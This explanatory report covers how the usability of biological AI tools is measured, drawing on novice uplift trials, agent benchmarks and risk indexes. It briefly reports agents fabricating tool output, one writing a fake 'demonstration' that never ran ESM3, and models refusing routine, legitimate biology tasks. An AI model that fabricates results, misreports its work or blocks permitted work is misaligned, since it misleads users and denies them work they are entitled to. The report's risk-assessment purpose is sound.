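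Users can rate a tool highly even when they get wrong answers or struggle with a task. *MetaMP Ecosystem for Unified, Auditable, and Benchmark-Ready Data* describes a test in which 24 people used a website about membrane proteins to answer six questions. They got 4.21 right on average, missing nearly a third, but gave the site 72.81 on a questionnaire modelled on the System Usability Scale (SUS), where a score over 68 commonly counts as above average. In *Design, Development, and Evaluation of an mHealth App*, an app for reporting the side effects of medical treatment scored 92.5, although three of the ten users failed one of the tasks or needed help with it.

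An assessor can measure how often novices mistake a wrong result for a correct one by asking each participant whether their result is correct and comparing the answer with the marking. Suppose six of 20 novices get the right answer and know it, and ten of the other 14 wrongly believe they have it too. Sixteen (80%) would report success, but only six (30%) would have succeeded. The ten confident errors are worth reporting separately, because people who notice a mistake can try again and these ten would not.

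### Observed task success

To measure a success rate, the assessor sets a task, decides in advance what counts as correct, and watches people attempt it. The assessor also needs to set the time limit and the help allowed, including help from AI, since both can affect the rate. Times are worth reporting separately for correct results, because a novice can reach a wrong result quickly.

Recording where each person gets stuck is just as useful, because moderate difficulties add up fast. Suppose a novice has an 80% chance of getting through each of the seven steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is

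0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. None of the steps looks like much of a barrier, yet four out of five novices fail.

A hosted version that removes the installation step would raise the figure only to 0.8⁶, or 26%, so a tool can get much easier to install without many more people getting correct results from it. If an agent also prepared the inputs and set the options without mistakes, four steps would remain and the figure would be 41%.

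The steps are unlikely to be independent, since a person who can install software can probably also reformat a file. In the extreme case, the same fifth of the novices would fail at every step, and the other 80% would finish. An assessor can avoid assuming independence by following the same people through the whole task and recording what share of those who reach each step complete it. The product of these shares is the overall success rate, even if the steps are not independent. Multiplying figures from separate studies with different participants does require that assumption.

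The calculation also allows only one try at each step. A second try with the same chance of success would raise the chance of completing a step from 80% to 96%. This helps when an installation fails and the user knows something went wrong, but not when the user believes a wrong output.

Small samples cause a different problem. Suppose that 20 novices attempt a task and none succeeds. It is tempting to report that novices can't do it. But if the true success rate is p, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

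(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If all 20 novices in a test fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 14%. At that rate, if 10,000 similar people could obtain the tool, about 1,400 of them would succeed. To bring the limit below 1%, an assessor would need to test 299 novices and see no successes.

Usability researchers often use much smaller groups, which are enough to learn what people generally think of a product. Brooke cites work showing that the SUS gives reliable results with eight to 12 users. But if all 12 users failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 22%. That limit also accounts only for chance in who was sampled. If the 20 novices were all literature students, their results would be weak evidence of how engineers would do.

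### Harmless substitute tasks

Assessors test usability with a harmless substitute task that uses the same tool and similar steps, because they can't responsibly ask volunteers to attempt something dangerous. For a protein design model, participants might try to make an industrial enzyme more stable. If most of them can't install the model or prepare its inputs for the enzyme, they would have the same trouble with any other protein, so the substitute gives fairly direct evidence about the computing steps.

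Results for the steps that depend on biology are harder to generalize to harmful goals. Well-studied harmless proteins come with tutorials, example files and published answers, and a novice may succeed by following one of these. A harmful goal might have no such guide, or it might be technically simpler. Safeguards on a hosted tool might also allow the enzyme task but block a dangerous one. If researchers name the tool in the instructions, participants don't have to do the first two steps.

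Other differences make a test underestimate what non-experts can do. Volunteers have a few hours and little reason to persist, whereas a determined person might spend months on the problem or find a collaborator with the missing skill. An assessor can measure part of this effect by allowing more time for the same task and counting how many more people finish.

Some substitutes are also smaller than the real task. Wang, Qian and colleagues checked each installation in DeployBench with a cut-down version of an experiment from the paper, such as training a model for a single pass through its data. Such a run shows that the main parts of the software work together, but not that the full experiment would give the right result.

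Testing novices on several substitute tasks can show how far a substitute can be trusted. If they succeed at similar rates on five harmless tasks that differ in their biology, the rate probably depends mostly on the tool, and it is more reasonable to expect a similar rate on a sixth. If the rates range from 10% to 70%, no single task can stand in for the one that nobody can test. Specialists could then judge which of the five is most similar to it, but the estimate would depend partly on their opinion.

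## Trials that measure what novices achieve with AI help

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people who lack a skill, set them tasks and let only some of them use AI. The uplift is the difference in task success between the two groups. Two trials of biology novices, one on a computer and one in a laboratory, appeared in February 2026.

### What an uplift trial compares

The comparison group can usually use the internet, because a novice without AI would still have a search engine. Keeping AI away from that group takes effort now that search engines show AI summaries. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the computer-based study for Scale AI and SecureBio, told participants to search through Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summaries. They also logged requests to the language models on their own platform, but could not rule out that someone used a chatbot elsewhere.

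In the laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the non-profit Active Site blocked AI tools, email and messaging, and let people read online forums but not post on them. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI anyway, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

The laboratory trial accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many had some grounding in biology.

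Assessors should not know which group the work came from. Active Site had two couriers mix the groups' samples before the assessors saw them. After the trial ended, but before the team knew who was in which group, it lowered the success threshold for one task to allow for the small amounts of DNA it had given participants.

Unlike a benchmark, which gives a model a well-written question and marks the answer, a trial requires the novice to work out what to ask and what to do with the reply. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, explains in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that such trials measure a model's capability combined with people's ability to use it. For example, 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined pictures of failing experiments. More practised users might have got more help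 from the same models.

### Tasks on a computer

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the ten participants from mostly non-scientific fields answered six sets of questions, and the 47 who could program did two sets of coding tasks. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants with AI could use several leading models from 2025 and compare the models' answers.

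The headline figure, 4.16 times the accuracy of novices with the internet alone, has a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. It is an odds ratio, so "times the accuracy" overstates it slightly. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, which gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053. With AI, the odds and the success rate become:

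odds = 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22

success rate = 0.22 / (1 + 0.22) ≈ 0.18

Language models raised the novices' success rate from about 5% to about 18%. The confidence interval corresponds to success rates with AI of about 12% to 27%. This is a large improvement, but novices with AI still got about four out of five answers wrong.

Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts scored 22.2%. The comparison is unfair to the experts, though, because they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90.

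The language models often did better without the novices:

| Question set | Novices with language models | Language models alone |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, provides only weak evidence that participants improved on what the AI could do alone. A few participants found some of the questions in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for this test early.

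Most of the novices (83.1%) tried to check what the models told them. But checking takes knowledge that novices lack, and people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Participants also had trouble recognising their own mistakes. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI scored about 45% on average and those without scored about 35%. Language models helped novices judge their own answers, but novices' confidence was still far from a reliable guide to their accuracy.

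People with AI did better but also expressed more frustration in their written responses, so satisfaction was a poor guide to success here too.

### What the Python requirement leaves out

Everyone who did the coding tasks could already program. Someone who couldn't might have failed before getting to the biology part of a task, and the study included no biologists who can't program.

The ten people who answered the written questions can't fill this gap, and not all of them were new to computing. One had a computer science degree and was studying for another, and one had studied computer networking at college. The study therefore doesn't show whether a language model can help a non-programmer complete a task that involves code. Newer models can write and run much of that code themselves, so the requirement may matter less now, but someone would have to test this with people who can't program.

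The coding results also come from small groups, with 15 participants per task split between those with AI and those without. On one task, the average score was 16.7% without AI and 77.8% with it. Those figures would fit one of six people succeeding without AI and seven of nine succeeding with it.

AI made no clear difference on another coding task, Long-Form Virology, where participants scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. They had also given everyone the key scientific paper, so the internet group didn't have to find it. Similarly, if the organisers of a test of a biological AI tool give every participant the tool's name and a good tutorial, the uplift could look smaller because they have removed some of the work a language model would have done.

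### Tasks in a laboratory

Active Site's trial ran from June to August 2025. The team randomly assigned 77 novices to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked independently for up to 156 hours over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory with low-risk materials. They were given goals but no instructions for reaching them, and could try each task as often as they liked. The developers' safety filters were off, so those filters can't explain the result.

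The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and the production of a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so, compared with five of the 76 without:

| Task | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
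| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest (p = 0.059), and the language-model group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with language models and 63% of those without succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference.

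The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, more people succeeded in the language-model group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, and a few persistent people can raise the count at every step. A statistical model that used each person's furthest step estimated an 81% to 96% probability of some benefit, depending on the task.

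The low success rates make the main result hard to interpret. If two more people with language models had finished, their group's rate would have been 7.8%, ahead of the internet group's. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting novices' chances to about a quarter to AI more than doubling them. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It found no significant difference, but that doesn't show that AI fails to help novices in the lab.

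Active Site describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each. For the language-model group, this gives 0.69 × 0.16 × 0.18 ≈ 2%, well below the 5.2% who completed all three. The tasks were not independent, since participants had to keep cells alive before they could attempt virus production. Some participants were probably also better at all three tasks. Non-verbal reasoning scores predicted success at cell culture, but prior biology experience, which was low for nearly everyone, did not.

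Participants also rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. In the last week, effort averaged 5.1 with language models and 5.4 without, mental demand 5.0 and 5.2, and frustration 4.1 and 4.5. Individual ratings typically differed from the average by about two points, so these gaps are small and the models didn't make the work feel much easier. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models helped, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

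### Why the models didn't help more

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis based on the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at a part of the cloning task that needs no laboratory skill. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a list and a suitable method for joining them.

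The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right. The notebooks showed what people actually used in their last attempt: 33 had the right pieces, and 29 of those also had the right method. This changes the apparent success rate for the hands-on work:

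12 / 56 ≈ 21% in the original analysis

12 / 29 ≈ 41% in the reanalysis

A lack of practical skill was only part of the problem. The transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice, and novices who couldn't recognize it used it in the laboratory.

The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. These counts also cover only the language-model group, so researchers would need the same recount for the internet group, which had a slightly higher success rate on this task, to find out how much of the lack of uplift bad advice explains.

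Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. This is a reasonable prediction, but comparing models' advice doesn't show how many novices would follow it successfully, so measuring that for current models will require a new trial.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

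Many biosecurity experts have regarded tacit knowledge, the skill people learn mainly by practice, as a major protection against biological weapons, because written instructions don't turn a newcomer into a competent scientist. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues this at length, examining past weapons programmes and stressing how teams are organised as well as what individuals know. Zhang and colleagues cite the book when they call expertise and tacit knowledge one of the most important historical barriers, though they think AI may be lowering it.

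Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio's contribution from October, argue that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn, by their estimate |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a whole protocol, recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
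| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but they dispute the older view that someone needs it to cause harm. They argue that the simplest routes require only basic skills. To show how common those skills are, they point to the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022, and to the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year. But most of those students have teachers and colleagues to learn from, so the numbers are weak evidence about people working alone.

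Active Site's trial is better evidence because its participants had no teacher. More than half of those with only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. The poor results in molecular cloning partly reflect wrong choices participants made before starting the lab work. The evidence on basic laboratory skills therefore favours Jia and colleagues.

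The trial provides much less evidence about the rest of the older argument, which concerns organisational work such as setting up a laboratory, obtaining supplies and coordinating a team. Participants did not have to do any of this. They had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project. Even so, only about 6% completed all three core tasks.

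Using software takes tacit knowledge too, such as a sense of when a predicted protein structure looks wrong. Jia and colleagues distinguish muscle memory from "weak" tacit knowledge, which experts could write down but often don't. Most of the tacit knowledge needed to run a biological AI tool is probably weak. Novices can get whatever part of it experts have written down from a language model, so they may overcome this barrier sooner for software than for laboratory work.

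### What the trials say about a particular tool

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what an AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. Zhang and colleagues measured how well novices answered questions and completed coding tasks, while Active Site measured how well novices handled cells, DNA and laboratory equipment. Neither result supports a claim about whether novices can use a protein design model.

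No published trial appears to have asked novices to operate a biological AI tool from start to finish. Active Site mentions biological design tools as a possible extension of its method. RAND's study of such tools tested only AI agents working alone.

Even a trial with the right tool could be misread, because uplift and usability are different quantities. If 60% of novices can use a tool unaided and 60% can use it with a language model, the uplift is zero, but the tool is easy to use. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with large uplift but a low success rate. To judge how usable a tool is, an assessor should look at the success rate in each group before comparing the groups.

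A suitable trial would set a harmless task and give every participant access to the same tool, so that availability didn't affect the result. It would recruit people with biology but no programming, people with programming but no biology, and people with neither. Active Site calculated that it needed about 75 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. Three kinds of novice, each split into a group with AI and a group without, would therefore require about 450 people. The researchers should also have an AI agent attempt the task alone, since novices may make its results worse.

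These trials are also slow. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and developers launched four leading models while it was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check benchmark results, and tightening a model's safeguards if a trial finds a problem. This works only for hosted models, because a trial of a tool with open weights would have to finish before the release to influence who can obtain it.

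## AI agents that run the tool for the user

The novices in these trials did the work themselves and asked an AI for advice. An agent can also do the work for a novice, who may never see the tool.

The definition of usability still applies, since the user either gets a correct result or doesn't. But usability is now a property of the tool and the agent together, so a better agent can raise it even if the tool doesn't change.

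Suppose 1,000 people can obtain a protein design model with open weights, and 5% of them can get a correct result from it unaided. That makes 50 people. Then 600 of them get an agent whose users succeed 40% of the time:

400 × 0.05 + 600 × 0.40 = 20 + 240 = 260

If a better agent raises the 40% to 60%, the total becomes 380, even though the model file is the same one everyone downloaded at the start. An assessor who tested the model on unaided novices and never retested it would be off by a factor of more than seven.

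*Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) tested six agents on 120 realistic queries to a public database of genetic sequences, which people normally search by setting filters on a web page. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3% across agents. When Luebbert's team added a program that fetches records from the same database in a fixed, repeatable way, every agent scored above 90%, and the best scored 99.7%.

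Agents can also be inconsistent. One agent returned 106, 15 and 5 records when given the same query three times, and the correct number was 266. A novice who asked only once would have had little reason to suspect that most of the data was missing.

Evaluators therefore need to report the agent's name and version with any usability figure for a tool, as well as the user, the task and the date. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends evaluating AI systems and biological tools in combination when assessing risk.

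### RAND's test of the first steps

In the study RAND published in June 2026, Lee and colleagues tested agents built on four closed models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) and three open-weight models (DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6).

The agents first answered 61 questions about which tool suits a job, once with 53 options to choose from and once with none. Thirty-two were plain questions about a function, such as generating protein structures, and 29 described a research scenario that carried some risk. Six of the seven agents scored above 80% on the plain multiple-choice questions, and all seven did slightly worse without the options. On the scenarios, many scores fell to between roughly 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, but agents that answered nearly everything also did worse. The scenarios did not reuse the plain questions, so they may simply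 have been harder.

The agents then tried to operate two tools, with ten attempts at each version of each task. They had to use a model that scores mutations to recompute figures from the model's paper, after the researchers had removed the tables. They also had to use ESM3, a protein design model, to redesign proteins, one of which was green fluorescent protein, a harmless protein that glows. The researchers checked six things about each redesign, including whether the agent had used ESM3 and whether the new protein had the right length.

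Agents that attempted the tasks often succeeded, but few did so every time. On the fluorescent protein, the open-weight models were about as reliable as the closed ones. (ESM3 comes with a tutorial on redesigning this very protein, and Lee and colleagues say the task was too easy to reveal a gap at the top.)

Many of the failures came from a single slip:

- Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked the fact that a structure file can leave out some of a protein's amino acids, and submitted proteins of the wrong length.
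- GPT-5.5 submitted proteins without the usual first amino acid, although its own output showed the problem.
- Grok 4.3 often decided that ESM3 could not run without a graphics processor, despite an assurance that it could, and wrote a "demonstration" that never used ESM3.

Lee and colleagues think a diligent person could prevent many such failures by asking follow-up questions, even without knowing the tool. That seems right for Grok's mistake, because anyone who reads the reply can ask the agent to try again. It is less convincing for a protein of the wrong length, which a novice would catch only by knowing that length matters or thinking to ask the agent to check it.

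The researchers also wrote several versions of each prompt, adding more biological detail each time to imitate users with more expertise. The added detail helped with the fluorescent protein, mainly once the prompt stated the correct length. With the more complicated protein, agents did worse as the detail increased, though refusals by the strongest models make that result harder to interpret. If a better-informed request doesn't reliably produce a better result, agents may narrow the gap between novices and biologists. But researchers wrote all the prompts, so the test can't show what a real novice would have asked for.

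### ABLE and a chain of eight tasks

SecureBio's ABLE benchmark, posted in September 2026, covers a longer piece of work, a dual-use protein design project. Cai and colleagues divided the project, whose details they withheld, into one planning task and eight execution tasks. They tested 15 models ten times on each task, and seven of the models refused every time.

Among the other eight, Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on every execution task:

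| Task | Gemini 3 Pro's rate of perfect scores |
|---|---|
| Find the protein's structure | 100% |
| Prepare the structure file | 100% |
| Identify the parts that must not change | 30% |
| Develop a design strategy | 30% |
| Choose a design tool | 100% |
| Generate new versions with the tool | 50% |
| Choose a tool to check them | 100% |
| Pick the best versions | 60% |

Cai and colleagues suggest estimating success on the whole project by multiplying the rates. The four rates of 100% make no difference to the product, so it comes to:

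0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

If the tasks are independent, the model has about a 2.7% chance of completing all of them, even though it succeeded every time at half of them. If the same runs tended to succeed at everything, the true figure could be as high as 30%, the model's lowest success rate on any single task. If success at one task tended to go with failure at another, the figure could be close to zero.

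The rates are also rough, because each comes from ten runs. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate for both of the 30% tasks were 10%, the product would be 0.3%; at 50%, it would be 7.5%. This makes the method fragile. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's product is zero because it never got a perfect score for identifying the parts that must not change. But ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, and the model earned about half marks on that task on average.

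Nor does 2.7% mean that agents are far behind people. Cai and colleagues recruited 11 experts who could program, and gave them three of the nine tasks, without AI help and with time limits of one to four hours:

| Task | Experts' average score | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Generate new versions with the tool | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
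| Pick the best versions | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The experts got perfect scores on the two execution tasks in about 50% and 30% of attempts, which multiply to 15%. Gemini's rates on the same two tasks multiply to 30%. Nobody measured the experts on the other six tasks, so their rate for the whole chain might be small too.

An agent can also try again cheaply. With a 2.7% chance per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed with a probability of

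1 − 0.973¹⁰ ≈ 0.24

and at least one of 50 with a probability of about 75%. As with any retry, this helps only a user who can tell which attempt worked.

Several of the weaker models failed in ways that had little to do with their skill in biology. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 often stopped before using any tool. Kimi K2 averaged 0.48 at generating new versions of the protein, but 0.96 in the runs where it didn't stop early. A person who typed "carry on" might have recovered some of the difference. Other agents invented the output of a tool they had never run, which is much worse for a novice because it may look real.

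### What the two tests leave out

RAND describes its tests as covering "initial" interactions with tools. Set against the seven steps of use, both studies have gaps:

| Step | RAND | ABLE |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that the tool exists, and choose it | Tested separately from operation | Tested separately from operation |
| Install it | The researchers did this | The researchers hosted the design tool |
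| Prepare the inputs | Tested | Tested |
| Set the options | Tested | Tested |
| Read the output | Tested in part | Tested on output that the researchers supplied |
| Recognise a wrong result | No user to test | No user to test |

Testing an agent's choice of tool separately from its use of the tool is sensible, because agents can be good at one and poor at the other. In *LiveMACE* (2026), a benchmark of agents that research financial markets, Qwen3-Max was the worst of four models at finding the right tool, scoring 0.736 out of 1, yet nearly 98% of its tool requests were valid. But separate tests don't show what happens when an agent chooses the wrong tool and carries on with it.

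ABLE has the same limitation throughout, because the researchers supplied the correct earlier answer wherever a task depended on one. An agent working alone would have to continue from its own answer, so a poor early design strategy could spoil every later step. However, a perfect score is a strict standard, and a real project might survive a slightly imperfect step.

Neither study tested novices. ABLE's experts worked without AI, and the RAND study had no human comparison group. The results are evidence about one factor in a novice's success rate, and measuring the others would require a human uplift trial.

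### Newer models

The models in ABLE all date from 2025, so its 2.7% figure is already old. SecureBio has since run the benchmark on newer models. According to SecureBio, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 tested in April 2026 performed about as well as other leading models on the runs it didn't refuse, but it refused so many that few were left to judge.

According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by June GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results so far on every ABLE task it would attempt, though it refused the highest-level planning. The announcement doesn't give success rates for each task, so we can't use it to recalculate the 2.7%, but a higher figure is likely. Gemini's two weakest tasks left the most room for improvement. If a newer model raised both from 30% to 80% and changed nothing else, the product of the success rates would rise from 2.7% to 19%.

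### Knowing biology and running software

An agent may fail at one of these tasks because it doesn't know enough biology or because it is bad at running the software. People fail for the same reasons, as when an engineer can't pose a design problem or a biologist can't open a terminal. The cause affects how long a barrier is likely to last, because better coding agents would remove the software failures without any progress in biology.

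*Same Biology, Different Scores*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents a benchmark of nine tasks, including two matched pairs in which the scientific content is identical but only one version requires code. Some models scored near the maximum on the version without code and near zero on the version that required it. The best model on the written version was not always the best on the code version. On tasks that mostly needed reasoning, access to code sometimes made results worse. Two pairs are very few, and the paper calls its evidence preliminary, but the results are a reason not to use a quiz score to predict whether an agent can operate a tool.

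Models have improved quickly at coding, and in some tests they are now weaker at biology than at coding. On its benchmark of DNA assembly tasks, SecureBio found that models beat human experts most consistently at coding, and were closer to the experts' level on tasks that required biological creativity. Similarly, in ABLE, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 prepared the structure file correctly every time but often fell short on design strategy, which requires judging how the protein works.

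*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) instead changed the tools and kept the model the same. The benchmark has 30 dual-use tasks in which a model proposes small changes to a protein. Each of 15 models first answered from its own knowledge, then revised its answers over up to four rounds with the help of six biological tools. The researchers looked up each proposal in existing laboratory measurements, which the models couldn't see, and made no proteins themselves.

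A score of 0 on this benchmark means that a model's proposals were no closer to the task's goal than the average measured change, and a score of 1 means they were one standard deviation closer. The pooled score was 0.359 without tools and 0.475 with them, so the models reached about three-quarters of the final score without any tool. The share of proposals in the top tenth of all measured changes rose from 21.4% without tools to 23.5% with them, compared with 10% for random guessing.

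Even the remaining quarter may not all come from the tools, because the models also had more rounds to revise their proposals. Wang and colleagues ran a comparison with extra rounds and no tools, but found it too noisy to separate the two effects. They report that models with low initial scores gained more. Chance would produce part of this pattern, since a model that scored low through bad luck will tend to score higher on a second attempt. In one task, using a tool made some models' proposals worse, because they relied on a signal that was nearly the opposite of the laboratory results.

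To use a tool well, an agent has to choose one that exists and runs, and also detect when that tool measures the wrong thing. A novice relying on the agent is unlikely to be able to correct the agent's mistakes.

### When the agent refuses

Seven models refused every task in ABLE, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were among the most capable of their time. To the user, this looks like a usability failure, because they have a login and the design tool is running, but they get no result. An assessor who counted refusals as failed attempts would give these models a success rate of 0% and rank them below models that can barely use the software.

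Refusal fits better under availability than usability because it depends on who is asking and why, while usability depends on how skilled the user and the agent are. The developer can also quickly change what the model refuses without making it any better at biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a class of requests that models should refuse to the general public but answer for verified researchers. OpenAI likewise reserves the most sensitive biological capabilities of GPT-5.6 for "trusted defenders".

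In the earlier example, suppose that the developer lets only 100 of the 600 people use the agent for protein design. The number who succeed falls from 260 to

900 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.40 = 45 + 40 = 85

although the agent's success rate is still 40% for anyone allowed to use it.

The classification is less tidy in practice, because refusals can be erratic. *Same Biology, Different Scores* found that giving a model a tool interface could trigger refusals that disappeared without it. Refusals also block legitimate work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that in one set-up with GPT-5.5, where agents had to judge whether routine biology tasks should go ahead, 60% of the tasks ended in refusal. The provider's automatic filter caused two-thirds of these refusals before the model could decide. A biologist with a harmless question would find it hard to distinguish such refusals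 from an unreliable program. An assessor can still treat them as limited availability, but has to record them as a percentage.

In its tests of GPT-5.5, SecureBio found that some responses declined the request but still contained part of a correct answer. Graders should therefore mark what the agent delivered separately from whether it declined.

The safest course is to report how often the agent refused, how often it succeeded when it didn't refuse, and how often it succeeded overall. Suppose an agent refuses 80 of 100 requests and succeeds at 15 of the other 20. Its overall success rate is 15%, which is what an ordinary user could expect on the test date. Its success rate when it didn't refuse is 75%, which is a better guide to what a vetted user whom it wouldn't refuse could expect, provided the 80 refused requests were no harder than the other 20.

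The second figure is unreliable when refusals are very common. Claude Fable 5 refused 87 of the 90 requests in DRYLAB-Bench and scored 0.754 on the three it answered, far above the pooled score, but three answers are too few to rank it. In the benchmark's refusal-adjusted scores, each refusal counts as 0, the same as the average measured change. A model that scores 0.6 when it answers but refuses half the time would therefore get 0.3, the same as a model that always answers and scores 0.3.

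One developer's refusals restrict access only through that developer's agent. SecureBio tested 52 models on requests from the public that they should refuse, and the highest and lowest refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points. So an assessor can't conclude from seven refusals in ABLE that agents in general are unavailable for protein design.

### When the capability is partly in the assistant

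So far, agents have relied on specialised tools to do the biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 models designed protein structures and sequences using reasoning and ordinary code instead. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five target proteins.

GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that 35 of the 322 candidates (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model and predecessor of RFdiffusion3, reported 19%. These rates come from different experiments, so they are only roughly comparable. On a computed benchmark, an unreleased OpenAI model met the design requirements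 in 43.7% of cases and RFdiffusion in 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

None of this measures usability for novices. OpenAI ran the project with a protein company, and the 10.9% describes how good the designs were, not how many people could have obtained them. But the project raises the question of what an assessor should score, because a rating for RFdiffusion doesn't cover someone who gets the shape from GPT-6.2, and a rating for GPT-6.2 alone leaves out the specialised models that completed the designs.

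A better unit to measure is the result, together with everything a person needs to get it. For these small proteins, one route to the result consists of RFdiffusion, a second model that supplies sequences, and a person or AI agent that can run both. Another route replaces RFdiffusion with GPT-6.2. A route is available only to people who can obtain every part, and its usability is the success rate of a specified user who has all the parts.

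People who can use more than one route should count once. Suppose 300 people can get the result with the specialised design tool and 500 with the general-purpose model, including 200 who could do either:

300 + 500 − 200 = 600

If the developer withdrew the specialised tool completely, the total would fall to 500, because only 100 of the tool's 300 capable users depend on it. Ratings of single tools can't show how many users depend on each one, whatever method combines the parts of a rating.

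An assessor can follow the design of DRYLAB-Bench and test the same agent with and without the specialised tool to measure how much the tool contributes. If the success rate barely changes, the capability comes mostly from the agent, and the terms of access to the agent matter more than those for the tool. The assessor needs to repeat the comparison for each new model, since the agent's contribution can grow while the tool stays the same.

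Agents may also change whether a tool is available at all. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they may become able to approximate restricted tools from published papers and open software. In a SecureBio benchmark that tests this, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it, and GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' published performance on average. This average doesn't measure who could set up the project or recognise a poor copy, so it doesn't show that a novice could do the same. But rebuilding a tool from a paper published without code or weights used to take months of specialist work, and an availability entry marked "paper only" now needs a note on what current agents can do with the paper.

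## How biological risk indexes score accessibility

Nobody can run a human trial or an agent test on every biological AI tool. Comparing them with a risk index takes less work. Researchers search for tools, rate each one on a few factors, and combine the ratings into a composite score, which is a single number or colour.

The main example is the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, which Webster, Moulange and colleagues published in September 2025 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe. *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025), an article from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, calls it the most comprehensive study of such tools to date. The index put 23% of the tools it scored in its top category, Red, and 61.5% of the Red tools were open source. Later reports repeat both figures.

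### From 1,131 tools to 13

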